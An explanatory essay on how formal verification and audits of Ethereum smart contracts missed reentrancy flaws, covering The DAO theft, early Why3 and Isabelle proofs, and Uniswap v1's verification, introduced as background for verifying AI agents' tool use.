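# Why formal verification of smart contracts missed reentrancy, and what that implies for verifying AI agents' tool use

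## Smart contracts, reentrant calls and what a proof covers

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and runs when someone calls one of its functions. Most run on Ethereum, where the main programming language is Solidity. Reentrancy is a flaw in which a contract hands control to outside code in the middle of an operation, and that code calls back in before the contract has updated its records. The most famous victim was The DAO, an investment fund run by a contract, which was attacked in June 2016. *Reentrancy Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Ressi, Spanò et al., 2026) cites estimates of about $908.6 million in total losses to such attacks. RareSkills' *smart contract security*, a guide for developers, cites a public list of 46 reentrancy attacks as of April 2023, a small share of all hacks.

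Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written description of what it should do. Smart contracts seem well suited to it because they are short, the machine that runs them follows simple rules, and programmers usually cannot patch them after deployment. Verifiers, detectors and auditors have missed reentrancy bugs since 2016, although the Ethereum website's guide *Formal verification of smart contracts* lists reentrancy among the bugs that the method can find when auditors and testers miss them. The reasons now matter outside finance because researchers have begun to propose similar proofs for AI agents, which are language models that operate other programs on a user's behalf.

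### How a contract pays someone

A user starts a transaction by calling a function of a contract, which may call other contracts, which may call others in turn. An external call is a call from one contract to code it does not control. *Smart contract security*, another guide on the Ethereum website, explains that an external call pauses the calling contract until the call returns. Nothing runs in parallel, so reentrancy is not a race between two programs. The attacker decides the order of events and gets the same result every time.

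A transaction is all-or-nothing. When a contract meets a condition its programmer has forbidden, it reverts, and Ethereum undoes the changes. A calling contract can also continue after an inner call fails, in which case Ethereum undoes only the inner call's changes.

Sending money is an external call too. A contract may include a function that runs when Ether, Ethereum's currency, arrives, for instance to log the payment or refuse it. Ethereum has no straightforward way to move Ether without running that code, as the Solidity team (2025) noted when it released version 0.8.31 of its compiler. For years programmers relied on a limit on gas, the unit in which users pay for computation. Every instruction costs some gas, and two built-in payment functions, `send` and `transfer`, passed on only 2,300 units, enough to log an event but not to call back. This protection silently assumed that instruction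 prices would never change, but they soon did. The team has now deprecated both functions in favour of a plain call, which by default sets no such limit. Ressi and colleagues still label contracts that pay with `send` or `transfer` "always safe", which is true only at current prices.

Ordinary user accounts, which a person controls with a private key, used to be the exception because they held no code. *EIP-7702* (Buterin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) proposed letting their owners attach code. The change is part of Ethereum's Pectra upgrade, which Solidity's developer forum listed for May 7, 2025. Some tokens create the same exposure because they notify the recipient of a payment by calling one of its functions.

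### One withdrawal, called back

Suppose a contract holds 100 units for its customers. One customer's record shows 10, and the other records add up to 90. The withdrawal function reads the customer's record, pays out that amount, and then sets the record to zero. This customer is itself a contract, and its code responds to the first payment by calling the withdrawal function once more.

| Step | Holdings | Customer's record | Owed to all customers |
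|---|---|---|---|
| Before the withdrawal | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| First call reads 10 and pays 10; the customer's code starts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Callback reads 10 and pays 10 | 80 | 10 | 100 |
| Callback sets the record to zero and returns | 80 | 0 | 90 |
| First call sets the record to zero and returns | 80 | 0 | 90 |

The customer has withdrawn 20 on a record of 10, so the contract holds 80 while the others can claim 90. Ten payments nested in this way would empty it. The all-or-nothing rule does not undo the payments, because no step failed. If the same two withdrawals had run one after the other, the second would have read a record of zero and paid nothing, and the contract would still hold the 90 that the others can claim.

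Whether a reentrant call succeeds in taking money can depend on how the code updates the record. The faulty example in *Security Considerations*, part of the Solidity manual, sets the record to zero, as above. If the function subtracted 10 instead, the first call would end by subtracting 10 from a record already at zero. Since version 0.8.0, Solidity treats that as an error by default, so the whole transaction would revert and the money would come back.

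One cure is to update the records before calling out. Programmers call this order checks-effects-interactions because the function checks the request, changes the contract's own state, and only then interacts with other accounts. In the example, the record drops to zero first, so when the customer's code starts, the contract holds 90 and owes 90, and the customer has nothing left to withdraw by calling back. If the payment fails, the function reverts and the record returns to 10.

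Solidity's manual calls this order foolproof. OpenZeppelin (2019), a company that publishes widely used contract libraries, was less satisfied, because the method depends on programmers applying it without mistakes, and the mistakes can be hard to see. *Reentrancy*, a page by the contract auditing firm ConsenSys Diligence, describes a function that credits a one-time bonus, calls the contract's own payout function, and only then marks the bonus as claimed. The bonus function makes no external call itself, but the payout function does, and a recipient can use that call to claim the bonus again.

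The other fix is a reentrancy guard, a lock that blocks calls to a contract's protected functions while one of them is running. OpenZeppelin's *Utilities* documents the standard version, in which the programmer marks functions as `nonReentrant` and all marked functions share a single lock. If the steps stay in their old order, the contract still reaches the state in the second row of the table, holding 90 against 100 owed while the customer's code runs. Unmarked functions can still be called during that time.

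### The kinds of reentrancy

The example above is single-function reentrancy, in which the callback enters the function that it interrupted.

In cross-function reentrancy, the callback enters a different function that shares state with the interrupted one. Suppose the contract also lets customers transfer credit to each other. During the payment, the customer's code transfers its credit of 10 to an accomplice. The withdrawal then sets the customer's record to zero, but the accomplice's record is now 10, so the contract owes 100 but holds only 90. Guarding only the withdrawal function does not prevent this.

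Cross-contract reentrancy is the same fault involving several contracts. If two contracts pay out from one shared ledger, the customer's code can receive a payment from the first and immediately withdraw from the second, because the ledger has not been updated and still shows 10. A lock inside the first contract does not block calls to the second.

In read-only reentrancy, the callback only triggers a read of a temporarily wrong value, which a second contract then acts on. For example, a lender might accept claims on the 100-unit contract as collateral and value them at the contract's holdings divided by its debts. During the payment that ratio is 90 to 100, so the lender prices each claim at 0.9 and may wrongly sell off a borrower's collateral. The first contract's books balance once the withdrawal ends. *Temporarily Restricting Solidity Smart Contract Interactions* (2024) still describes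 this as a new class of exploit.

Ressi and colleagues found that researchers and toolmakers had no agreed definition of reentrancy, and that detection tools differ even on whether the read-only kind counts. They proposed an operational definition in three parts. A contract is vulnerable if, while one of its public functions is running,

1. it makes an external call to code that an attacker controls;
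2. after that call returns, it updates its state in a way that depends on what the attacker did;
3. the attacker can re-enter during the call and bring the contract to a final state that no sequence of the same calls, made without reentrancy, could produce.

The first two conditions make reentrancy possible, and the third makes it harmful. To label contracts, the researchers expressed the third as a comparison of two states, each consisting of the stored variables plus the balance. σₙ is the state after n nested calls in one transaction, and σ′ₙ is the state after n separate calls. The contract is vulnerable if and only if σₙ ≠ σ′ₙ. In the example, holdings end at 80 after two nested withdrawals and at 90 after two separate ones. Read-only reentrancy is harder to detect this way because the contract that gives out the wrong value ends in the right state. The comparison detects the fault only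 if it includes the state of the contract that acted on the value, so Ressi and colleagues classify such cases as cross-contract reentrancy.

### What a verifier proves

A verifier needs a specification, a formal statement of what the contract should do. One common form is the Hoare triple {P} c {Q}, which means that if the precondition P holds before the code c runs, the postcondition Q holds when it finishes. For a withdrawal, P might be that the customer's recorded balance is r and the contract holds at least r. Q would then be that the recorded balance is zero and the contract's holdings have fallen by r.

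An invariant is a statement about a system's state that is meant always to hold. Here the natural one is that holdings cover what is owed, or

H ≥ r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ,

where H stands for the holdings and each r for one customer's record. No verifier can try every possible history of a contract, so it argues by induction over function calls. It shows that the invariant holds when the contract is new, with nothing held and nothing owed. It then shows for each public function that, if the invariant holds when the function starts, it holds when the function ends. From these two facts it follows that the invariant holds after any number of calls, in any order and with any inputs. Testing can never establish that much.

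If the method treats the payment in the faulty withdrawal as a plain subtraction, the function lowers both sides of the inequality by r. The inequality still holds, so the verifier reports a proof for the same contract that the table shows being robbed. The error is in the induction, which assumes that every function starts in a state where the invariant holds, whereas the callback starts when the contract holds 90 but owes 100.

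The meaning of "always" therefore matters, and published definitions differ. The Ethereum website's guide to formal verification requires properties to stay true "under every possible circumstance, without any exceptions". In the *Glossary* from Certora, which makes a verifier for contracts, an invariant should hold between calls to the contract's functions. Schaffranek, in *Formal Verification for Dummies, Episode 2*, points out that the strictest reading is unworkable, because a program updates its variables one at a time and must briefly break some relations between them. He requires the invariant to hold at deployment, after each transaction, and right before any external call, and he blames reentrancy bugs on forgetting the last requirement.

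When a call sends Ether, checking the invariant just before the call can miss a violation. Right before the payment, the example contract holds 100 and owes 100, so the invariant is true. The call itself transfers the money, so the contract falls short only as the customer's code begins to run. A weak invariant has to hold only when no function of the contract is running, while a strong invariant must also hold whenever control passes to outside code.

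The verifier also needs some model of that outside code. It usually uses havoc, which lets a variable take any value. What the proof covers depends on which variables are havocked. If the verifier havocs the variables of other contracts but keeps the caller's own records fixed, the proof in effect assumes that nobody calls back. If it havocs the caller's records as well, the proof covers every callback, but the verifier will also report failures that cannot happen, such as a stranger writing a million into a record that only the contract's own functions can change. Certora calls a model that includes every real behaviour, and perhaps some unreal ones, an overapproximation. An underapproximation leaves out some real behaviour. *Rich Specifications for Ethereum Smart Contract Verification* (2021) treats hostile outside code as a challenge that rarely arises in other fields of verification,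 because a proof can assume so little about it.

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true of the program under the stated assumptions. Certora gives loop unrolling, in which the tool checks a limited number of iterations and ignores the rest, as an example of an unsound shortcut. Even a sound verifier will prove the faulty withdrawal correct if it is given the assumption that payees do nothing.

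### Proofs, detectors and audits

All three give quite different assurances, though people often speak of each as "checking" a contract. A pattern-based detector searches the code, or a test run, for a pattern that tends to accompany the bug. Ressi and colleagues extracted the rules of the main tools and found them incompatible. Solhint warns of any write to storage after an external call. Mythril requires a low-level call that forwards more than 2,300 gas, followed by a write. ConFuzzius reports the bug only when a test run reads a storage slot before such a call and writes to the same slot after it. Solhint's rule treats the guarded withdrawal as a fault, although the guard stops the double payment. When a detector reports nothing, it shows only that its pattern was absent, and the patterns are unreliable. On 143 small contracts built to stress them, the best conventional tool scored 0.76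 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and missed bugs.

In an audit, people read the code. The contract security guide on Ethereum's website warns developers that auditors will not catch every bug. But auditors can question the specification, which a verifier takes as given. They may ask, for example, whether the payee could be hostile, or whether anyone else relies on a number that is temporarily wrong.

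### Four ways to miss a bug

When a contract fails after someone has verified it, the verification may have missed the bug in any of these ways:

1. Nobody ran the verifier on the code that failed. The proof may concern an earlier version, or one contract in a system whose fault lay in another.
2. The verifier's model assumed that outside code was harmless. The proof that treats a payment as a subtraction is of this kind. It is valid for a world without callbacks.
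3. The property was too weak, or the verifier checked it at the wrong moment. "After a withdrawal the customer's record is zero" is true in the last row of the table, when the money has gone. For the wrong moment, take the same contract with a guard on every function that changes its state. Its holdings cover its debts at the end of each function, whatever the payee does, and a lender can still read 90 against 100 halfway through.
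4. The tool was unsound. It reported a proof of something false, even under its own stated assumptions.

The verifier itself is faulty only in the last case. The others are mistakes about what the proof covered, and one can hide another. For example, a team that corrects its model of outside code may then discover that its property was already too weak.

### Agents, tool calls and shared state

An agent is a language model that chooses and makes tool calls to carry out a task. A tool call is a request to an outside program or service, such as a mailbox search, a database update or a bank transfer. Shared state is the data that these calls read or change and that other people and programs can also change, such as messages, database rows and account balances. An agent that reads a balance of 100 and then orders a payment of 10 is relying on nobody having moved the money in between.

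## The DAO theft of 2016 and verifiers that left out external calls

The DAO was a venture fund without managers. Investors bought voting rights with ether and voted on which projects to finance, while a contract held the money and carried out the decisions. By 26 May 2016, about three weeks into the sale, the fund had raised 11.5 million ether, which was worth $150 million and made up 16% of all ether in existence, according to Mark, Zamfir and Sirer (2016) in *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on “The DAO”*. They objected to the fund's voting rules, which they thought gave investors reasons to vote against what they really believed about a project. Three weeks later, an attacker used reentrancy to take about a third of the money.

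### Warnings before the theft

The bug was already known by then. CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016) traces the alarm to a GitHub user named chriseth, who in early June "casually pointed out a terrible, terrible attack on wallet contracts", in the words of Peter Vessenes, founder of the Blockchain Foundation. Chriseth was Christian Reitwiessner, an Ethereum developer who worked on Solidity and who a month later wrote a proof that took callbacks into account. Vessenes blogged about the attack, and a Reddit user connected with Maker, another Ethereum project, picked it up. The news then reached Slock.it, which had developed The DAO's code.

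On 12 June, Slock.it said it had patched that code and urged The DAO to adopt the new version. Slock.it's founder, Stephen Tual, said no DAO funds were at risk because other features of the contract prevented anyone from exploiting the flaw. CIO's *A blockchain 'smart contract' could cost investors millions* quotes this assurance and notes that it turned out to be wrong.

Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), written by the Cornell computer scientist Emin Gün Sirer on the day of the theft, reports that experts had already been involved. The security firm Least Authority had described the reentrancy problem in an audit of Ethereum's virtual machine, the system that runs contracts, and Slock.it had asked the designer of Solidity to review The DAO itself. Sirer concluded that if Solidity's own designer could not make such a contract secure, nobody could.

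So the reviewers knew the pattern, and Slock.it had even looked for it in The DAO. The informal argument that the pattern could do no harm there was wrong. A verifier could in principle have tested that argument if someone had written it down as a property of the code.

### How the money left

The attack was still going on when Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's creator, announced it on 17 June. The DAO had no function for simply taking money out. An investor who wanted to leave had to split off, and the contract then moved the investor's share into a new "child DAO", where it had to stay for 27 days. Daian (2016), in *Analysis of the DAO exploit*, went through the code of the split function, which did four things in this order:

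1. It worked out the investor's share from the investor's record.
2. It moved that share into the child DAO.
3. It paid the investor any reward still owing, using a plain call with no limit on gas.
4. It set the investor's record to zero.

When the attacker's code received the reward payment, it called the split function again. The record still showed the attacker's full balance, so the contract moved the same share a second time, and then many more times in one transaction. This is the faulty withdrawal from the previous section, except that the contract handed over control during the small reward payment and lost the money in a separate transfer. Someone who examined only the large transfer could have missed the danger. Daian also found that the developers had fixed this pattern, in the same function, in an update that the running contract had not yet received.

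Estimates of the loss vary because the first ones came out while the attack was under way. Sirer put it at more than 2 million ether, or $40 million. A day later Fortune (2016) put it at more than $60 million and quoted a letter, supposedly from the attacker, that gave the figure as 3,641,694 ether, just under a third of what the fund had raised. Hacking Distributed (2016) reported on 28 June that a group of friendly hackers had then used the same flaw to move the rest, originally worth about $100 million, out of the attacker's reach.

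The 27-day wait gave the community time to respond. *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (Buterin, 2016) described a proposal for a "soft fork", a change to the network's rules that would make any transaction taking ether out of The DAO or its children invalid. Recovering the money eventually took a hard fork, a deeper rule change that overrode what the contract's code would have done. Buterin also advised programmers to keep no more than about $10 million in most contracts until better tools existed, and named formal verification among the tools that could win grants. *Thinking About Smart Contract Security* (Buterin, 2016), published two days later, lists known contract failures. It classes The DAO and a token from Maker under reentrancy, and also includes ordinary mistakes such as mixed-up names and secret numbers that anyone could read.

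### No formal tool and no specification

Nobody seems to have run a formal tool on The DAO before the theft. Neither Buterin's announcement nor Sirer's reaction mentions one. The nearest thing was an automated analyser that researchers were running on live contracts that same month. Hacking Distributed's *Posts from June 2016* (2016) lists their article. But the tool looked for "unchecked sends", in which a contract ignores a failed payment, and Sirer called that bug related to reentrancy but distinct from it.

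A verifier would also have had nothing to check the code against, because The DAO had no independent specification and hardly any comments in its code. Sirer therefore doubted that "hack" was the right word, since calling a behaviour unwanted requires some statement of what people wanted. In the letter that Fortune quoted, the writer took advantage of the missing specification by describing the repeated split as a feature of the code and claiming the ether as a rightful reward.

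That position is hard to answer if the code is the only statement of the investors' agreement. One more sentence would have been enough, for example that an investor who leaves takes out their own share once. Reitwiessner and Yoichi Hirai made a related point that September in their slides *Formal verification of smart contracts*, written for an Ethereum conference. They noted that source code is already a formal statement, so a second one helps only if people can understand it better than the first. They suggested checking short properties, such as whether the sum of all balances stays fixed or whether a contract can get stuck.

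### The verifier in Solidity's compiler

Ethereum had an experimental verifier at the time. Solidity's compiler could translate a contract into the language of Why3, a platform for proving programs correct. The programmer wrote conditions into the source code as annotations, Why3 turned the program and its conditions into logical formulas, and automated provers tried to show that the formulas were always true.

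Reitwiessner said the translation worked only for some contracts that made no calls to other contracts, a limit that "of course excludes any contract that transfers Ether or tokens". The DAO transferred both. The tool could not be used on any contract that reentrancy threatens, so it gave no false assurance about reentrancy. It was still incomplete in September, when *Dev Update* (Reitwiessner, 2016) listed covering the whole of Solidity as future work.

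The method worked within its limits. The September slides show a small token contract whose transfer function subtracts an amount from one customer's balance and adds it to another's. Why3 could prove that this leaves the sum of all balances unchanged, assuming the total fits into the 256 bits that Ethereum uses for a number. No outside code runs during that function, so it is enough to check that a condition holds at the start and at the end.

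*Dev Update* also announced that Ethereum had hired Hirai as a formal verification engineer. Hirai thought verification made sense as a profession only in rare situations, and that Ethereum was one, partly because its programs carry a lot of money and are tricky to get right. Hirai also warned that somebody has to write down what people expect of a program, because a machine cannot sense it. In Hirai's experience, a person then has to give the prover more and more hints until they notice a bug, often in the specification.

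### Reitwiessner's proof of concept

By early July 2016, within weeks of the theft, Reitwiessner had sketched a way to include payments in the proof. He posted it on GitHub, under the name chriseth, as *Formal verification for re-entrant Solidity contracts*. The example is a crude crowdfunding contract with one stored number, `shares`, and a balance of ether. Its only function lets a caller withdraw any amount up to `shares`. The function subtracts the amount from `shares`, sends the ether by a plain call, and undoes everything if the payment fails.

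Reitwiessner's condition concerns the difference

D = shares − balance,

and requires that the withdrawal function leave D exactly as it found it. The function's own steps meet this condition easily, since a withdrawal lowers both numbers by the same amount. The new part is the description of the payee's code, which the verifier knows nothing about. If the payment fails, the model says, the contract's state is what it was when the call began. If it succeeds, `shares` and the balance may both have taken on any values at all, provided D is the same as when the call began. This is a limited kind of havoc.

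Induction on the depth of nested calls justifies assuming that callbacks preserve D, even though the assumption looks circular. Outside code cannot write directly to a contract's storage. Apart from sending the contract money, it can only call the contract's functions, and the proof shows that each function preserves D if any callbacks made while it runs also preserve it. A callback with no further callback inside it therefore preserves D, so a function interrupted only by such callbacks does too, and the same reasoning extends to any depth.

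Suppose the contract starts with 100 shares and a balance of 100, and someone withdraws 30.

| Moment | Shares | Balance | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the withdrawal | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Payee's code starts, shares reduced first (safe order) | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Payee's code starts, shares not yet reduced (unsafe order) | 100 | 70 | 30 |

In the safe order, D is 0 when the payee's code starts, when the call returns, and at the end. Reitwiessner invited readers to try the unsafe order by moving the subtraction to a later line, and wrote that Why3 "should tell you that it was not able to verify the condition".

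The posted code fails its condition after that change, but for a reason that has little to do with reentrancy. The subtraction acts on a local copy of `shares`. When it comes after the call, its result never reaches the returned state, so the function ends with D at 30 instead of 0. In a real contract the late subtraction would take effect, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that kept the subtraction's result would also reject the unsafe order. The posted model also doesn't check D when the call begins. It requires the outside code to preserve whatever value D has at that point, including the 30 in the last row.

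Reitwiessner called the work a proof of concept that experts still had to check, and he listed its gaps. The model left out ether sent with a call, which the contract would have to reject. It had no matching condition for deployment, so nothing fixed D's starting value. The compiler's translator could not yet produce such a model. A bug in the compiler or in Ethereum's virtual machine could also break a contract whose source code was correct. The example also had no access control, so a stranger could withdraw the money without changing D.

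On 26 July, Reitwiessner presented the example at an Ethereum boot camp as "verified to be safe against re-entrant calls" and mentioned incoming ether in the fine print. The slides, *Formal verification of smart contracts*, still listed conditions that span several contracts under future steps. In early September, a user reported on GitHub that the online compiler produced different Why3 code for the same contract and Why3 stopped with an error at the line stating the invariant.

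### An inequality that pointed the wrong way

Hirai, who had not yet joined the project, commented on the proof on 9 July. He noted, among other things, that the Solidity source tested whether the amount was less than `shares`, while the Why3 version tested whether it was less than or equal. Strictly speaking, the proof therefore did not apply to the Solidity contract.

Hirai's other suggestion dealt with incoming ether. If someone sends the contract 10 ether unasked, the balance rises, D changes and the equality fails, though the contract is only richer. Instead of having the contract refuse the money, Hirai proposed weakening the condition to an inequality:

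D before ≤ D after.

The inequality was meant for people who "don't mind more Ether in the contract", but it has the opposite effect, so its sign must be reversed. D is shares minus balance, so extra ether lowers it. If shares stay at 70 and the balance rises from 70 to 80, D falls from 0 to −10, which the inequality forbids. A loss of ether raises D, which the inequality allows. In the posted model, it would even allow the unsafe order, where D goes from 0 to 30.

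Reitwiessner thanked Hirai for the suggestion and repeated the inequality in the same direction, and nobody on the page corrected it. This was a comment on a sketch, and both men understood the subject better than almost anyone else at the time. Still, the mistake fits Hirai's own observation about where the bugs tend to be, and a prover would have proved the reversed condition without reporting an error.

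Reitwiessner was right that conditions of this type must be transitive, meaning that if a condition allows each step in a series, it must also allow the combined change. This matters because outside code may call back several times in a row, changing the contract's state each time. Equality and "less than or equal" are transitive, but a programmer could easily write a condition that isn't. Reitwiessner suggested that the verifier should also prove transitivity.

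### A contract that tested its own invariant

A programmer can also have the contract check its invariant as it runs, instead of proving it beforehand. Peter Borah wrote a 31-line token contract of this kind to show how the idea can go wrong, and Sirer discussed it that July in Hacking Distributed's *Reentrancy Woes in Smart Contracts*. The contract's deposit, transfer and withdraw functions each began by comparing its ether with a stored total of what it owed customers, and stopped if the ether was less than the total.

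The withdrawal function deliberately broke the usual rule by paying first and updating its records afterwards. Its opening test still defeats the simplest attack. In the previous section's example, the contract would hold 90 against a recorded total of 100 when the customer's code starts, so an immediate second withdrawal would fail the test. Sirer praised the style as excellent defensive programming, but the contract was still open to theft.

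One weakness was that the contract checked the invariant only at the start of each function. After the payment, the withdrawal lowered the total and cleared the customer's record, relying on a balance it had read before the outside code ran. Callbacks could have changed the contract's records in the meantime, and the contract didn't check the invariant again after those final writes.

The next function to run would test the invariant again, but by then the comparison was too weak to detect the damage. An earlier version of the contract had required the ether and the stored total to be exactly equal. Anyone could disable that version by sending it a tiny payment, after which the two numbers would never match again, so the equality became an inequality that allowed a surplus of ether. A surplus can arise because the contract received a gift or because its stored total dropped below what it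 really owes, in which case the apparent surplus is other people's money. The test could not distinguish these cases, and it did not check the customers' individual records, which might have revealed the difference.

Sirer dated the bug to this change in a single comparison. The change had a sound reason, which is that a contract can receive unexpected ether, and Hirai proposed an inequality in the same month for the same reason. But allowing a surplus is safe only if something else guarantees that the contract's record of its debts is correct, and a reentrancy attack makes that record wrong.

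### Sirer's proposal to ban callbacks

Sirer gave programmers the familiar advice about external calls and added that a lock should cover every function, including those that make no external call. He also wanted the compiler to warn about code that breaks these rules.

The more radical proposal was to change Ethereum itself. When contract A called contract B, the virtual machine would by default block B, and any contract B called in turn, from calling back into A until the first call returned. Contracts that needed callbacks could explicitly enable them. Sirer expected the change to affect very few contracts and argued that it would not reduce expressiveness, because callbacks would still be available.

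Such a rule would have greatly helped verification, because the machine would have enforced the no-callback assumption for every contract that kept the default setting. It would also have stopped the lender in the previous section from reading a temporarily wrong value, since the lender reads that value by calling the contract while it is paying out. Sirer conceded that errors involving several contracts would remain. The double withdrawal from a shared ledger, described earlier, is an example. Sirer called the proposal "a bit hacky" and asked for better ones. Ethereum still permits callbacks by default, so contracts and their verifiers have to handle them case by case.

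### The F* tools and failed payments

*Short Paper*, a draft that Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues at Microsoft Research, the French institute Inria and Harvard circulated in August, describes two further tools. Both translate contracts into F*, a programming language whose types can carry logical conditions, so checking a program's types proves properties of the program. One tool starts from Solidity source code. The other starts from bytecode, the compiled form that Ethereum stores, and can prove, for instance, that a given call uses at most 390 units of gas.

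Only 396 of the 112,802 contracts on Ethereum had their source code on the public site that the group used. The Solidity tool, which did not support loops and some other features, could translate 46 of those.

The group ran one automatic check on these contracts. It required that after a payment fails, a function either stop and undo its changes or leave the contract's stored data alone. The draft reported that only a handful of the 46 passed and described this as a sign of widespread vulnerabilities. The version published in October, *Formal verification of smart contracts*, states more cautiously that several failed.

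This rule deals with unchecked sends, and a contract can follow it while remaining open to reentrancy. The DAO's code was written to stop if the reward payment failed, so the rule would not have flagged that line, and during the theft the payments succeeded. Bhargavan and colleagues said their check was not sufficient against reentrancy, because nothing guaranteed that the changes before and after a call preserved the contract's invariant. A person would still have to write a specification and a proof of that by hand.

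The paper also uses the simplest possible model of outside code. Under its condition for `send`, the contract's stored data is exactly the same after the payment as before. Given the gas limit on `send`, that was a fair description in 2016. The paper gives no such condition for the plain call that The DAO used, where it would have been false.

Even specialists confused the two kinds of payment. The August draft illustrates reentrancy with a small bank contract that pays by `send` and an attacker whose code calls back during the payment. The October version changes the payment to a plain call and explains that using `send` would have mitigated the attack.

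### Hirai's proof of the Deed contract

On 1 November 2016, Hirai published *Formal Verification of Deed Contract in Ethereum Name Service*, which presents a proof about a contract intended for actual use. The contract is small and holds money for a naming service on Ethereum. Hirai analysed its bytecode in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

Hirai treated a run of the contract as a game between the contract and the world. The contract's code determines its moves, while the world's behaviour is unrestricted. Whenever the contract calls another account, the world may let the call succeed, make it fail, or call back into the contract and change its storage and balance. Hirai's method requires a proof that the invariant holds every time the contract loses control, whether by returning, failing or calling another account. The proof may assume that the invariant holds when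 control comes back.

Hirai credited this idea to Reitwiessner's Why3 work, but the new version was stricter because it required the invariant to be true at the moment of the call. If the invariant in the crowdfunding example were "shares minus balance is 0", the unsafe order would violate it as soon as the payee's code started, because the difference would be 30. This is a strong invariant in the sense of the previous section, and industrial verifiers later adopted the same requirement.

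The main result was that while the deed is active, only the registrar, the account in charge of it, can reduce the contract's balance. If anyone else calls the contract during that time, the balance afterwards is no smaller than before, the deed is still active and the registrar is the same. The theorem applies to any single call, including one made deep inside a chain of callbacks. Hirai realized that the deed had to be active only when the proof failed in Isabelle without that condition, and took this as evidence that theorem provers can reveal vulnerabilities.

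However, the result is a weaker test of reasoning about callbacks than it sounds. Hirai proved only that the account contains either the Deed program or, after the contract has destroyed itself, no program. This invariant doesn't cover money, but it was enough because the functions that pay out first check that the caller is the registrar or that the deed is no longer active. In the calls the theorem covers, the contract never passes control to another account, so no callback can interfere with its balance. A fund like The DAO has to pay its ordinary investors, so it would have needed an invariant about its accounting.

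Hirai's model did allow a contract's balance to rise when its code is not running, since another contract can self-destruct and send it its remaining ether, and miners can direct their rewards to it. A contract cannot refuse such payments, so Reitwiessner's plan of rejecting incoming ether could not have ensured that his equality always held.

Hirai acknowledged several shortcuts in the document. The analysis ignores gas, stops when a contract runs another account's code as its own, and proves only that certain bad things do not happen. Hirai had written a new model of Ethereum's virtual machine but had not yet run the standard tests on it, and was still finding more problems in the verification setup than in the contracts. Hirai would nevertheless have considered this much work for any contract holding over $100,000. The analysis also assumes that the invariant holds after each external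 call. Justifying this assumption requires induction on how deeply the callbacks nest, which Hirai had not yet carried out in Isabelle.

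## Uniswap v1, 2018 to 2020: a proof that assumed a well-behaved token

Hirai's theorem covered only calls in which the Deed contract never handed control to another contract. Uniswap, an exchange for tokens on Ethereum, hands over control in every trade because it must call the traded token's contract. Its first version is the clearest case of a formally verified contract with a reentrancy flaw. It went live on 2 November 2018, after a formal verification that found no problems, and in April 2020 an attacker used reentrancy to empty one of its pools.

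A token is a contract that records who owns how many units of something. Most tokens follow ERC-20, a standard list of functions that includes `transfer`, which sends the caller's tokens, and `transferFrom`, which lets a contract collect tokens that their owner has authorised it to take. Uniswap v1 has a separate exchange contract for each token, which holds reserves of that token and ether. Liquidity providers supply both reserves and earn a fee on each trade. Nobody at Uniswap has to approve a new token. Erins (2019), in *Formal Verification and Incentive Simulation as Necessary Complements in Smart Contract Security*, notes that anyone can create an exchange for one, and that the exchange then runs by itself.

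### The constant-product rule

Uniswap sets prices by a formula. Let x be the reserve of tokens and y the reserve of ether. A trader who pays in a tokens receives b ether, where b is chosen so that the product of the reserves stays the same:

(x + a)(y − b) = xy, and therefore b = ay / (x + a).

With reserves of 100 tokens and 100 ether, the product is 10,000. A trader who pays in 100 tokens gets 50 ether, which leaves 200 tokens and 50 ether in the pool. The next 100 tokens would buy only about 16.7 ether, since ether has become scarcer in the pool. Buying all the ether would take an infinite number of tokens.

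The real contract also charges 0.3%. Adams, Zinsmeister and Robinson (2020), in *Uniswap v2 Core*, give the condition that the first version enforced as

(x₁ − 0.003a) · y₁ ≥ x₀ · y₀,

where x₀ and y₀ are the reserves before the trade and x₁ and y₁ those after it. In the example, the trader receives about 49.92 ether instead of 50, and the product rises to about 10,015. The guarantee to liquidity providers is therefore an inequality: trading never lowers the product.

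Rounding could lower the product of the two reserves. Ethereum calculates in whole numbers, so the contract has to round its divisions. Suppose, ignoring the fee, that a trader pays 50 units into reserves of 100 and 100, whose product is 10,000. The exact payout is 33⅓. Paying out 33 raises the product to 10,050, while paying out 34 lowers it to 9,900. The units are tiny in practice, but an error in the trader's favour could add up over many trades.

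### What Runtime Verification proved

Hayden Adams, who created Uniswap, used a grant from the Ethereum Foundation to hire the company Runtime Verification to prove properties of the code before it ran. *A Short History of Uniswap* (Adams, 2019) recounts how the company's team first wrote a mathematical model of the exchange and then a specification for the code. The specification rearranged the arithmetic to keep rounding errors small and always in favour of the liquidity providers. Adams changed the contracts to match, made further fixes after a code review, and froze the code. The team then worked on proving that the frozen code had the desirable properties of the specification, which took longer than any other step.

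According to Erins, the proof covered the pricing model and four functions: `addLiquidity`, `removeLiquidity`, `ethToTokenSwapInput` and `ethToTokenSwapOutput`. The last two let a trader buy tokens with ether. The team used KEVM, a formal model of Ethereum's virtual machine, and assumed the token contract was "well-behaved". The part of that assumption that matters for reentrancy is that a transfer moves the tokens and returns without letting anyone call the exchange in the meantime.

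The assumption made the work much easier. Erins, writing with Gauntlet, a company that promotes simulation as a complement to verification, tried a related kind of automated analysis on the same exchange. One run on a laptop took 30 minutes for `addLiquidity`, seven hours for `removeLiquidity` and eight hours for `ethToTokenSwapInput`. Most of the difficulty came from multiplying 256-bit numbers. The analysis was this slow even though Erins had removed the external calls and replaced the token with a few balances stored inside the exchange, so no token code ran.

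Erins thought that a verifier could in principle find the reentrancy attack by searching over possible token code, but that this would take far more computation. That is true of searching for an attack, but a proof of safety doesn't need to find the attacker's program. Reitwiessner's 2016 sketch had avoided the search by letting outside code do anything that preserved the invariant.

### A last-minute review

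The results arrived about a week before Devcon, the Ethereum conference where Adams planned to launch. Adams summarises them as "No issues found!" But the Runtime Verification team also told Adams that nobody had studied Uniswap adequately for reentrancy attacks, so Adams asked Philip Daian, who had analysed the attack on The DAO, to review the code. The day before the launch, Daian told Adams that reentrancy seemed impossible unless a token's transfer function was specifically designed to allow it. Daian didn't write a report because time was short.

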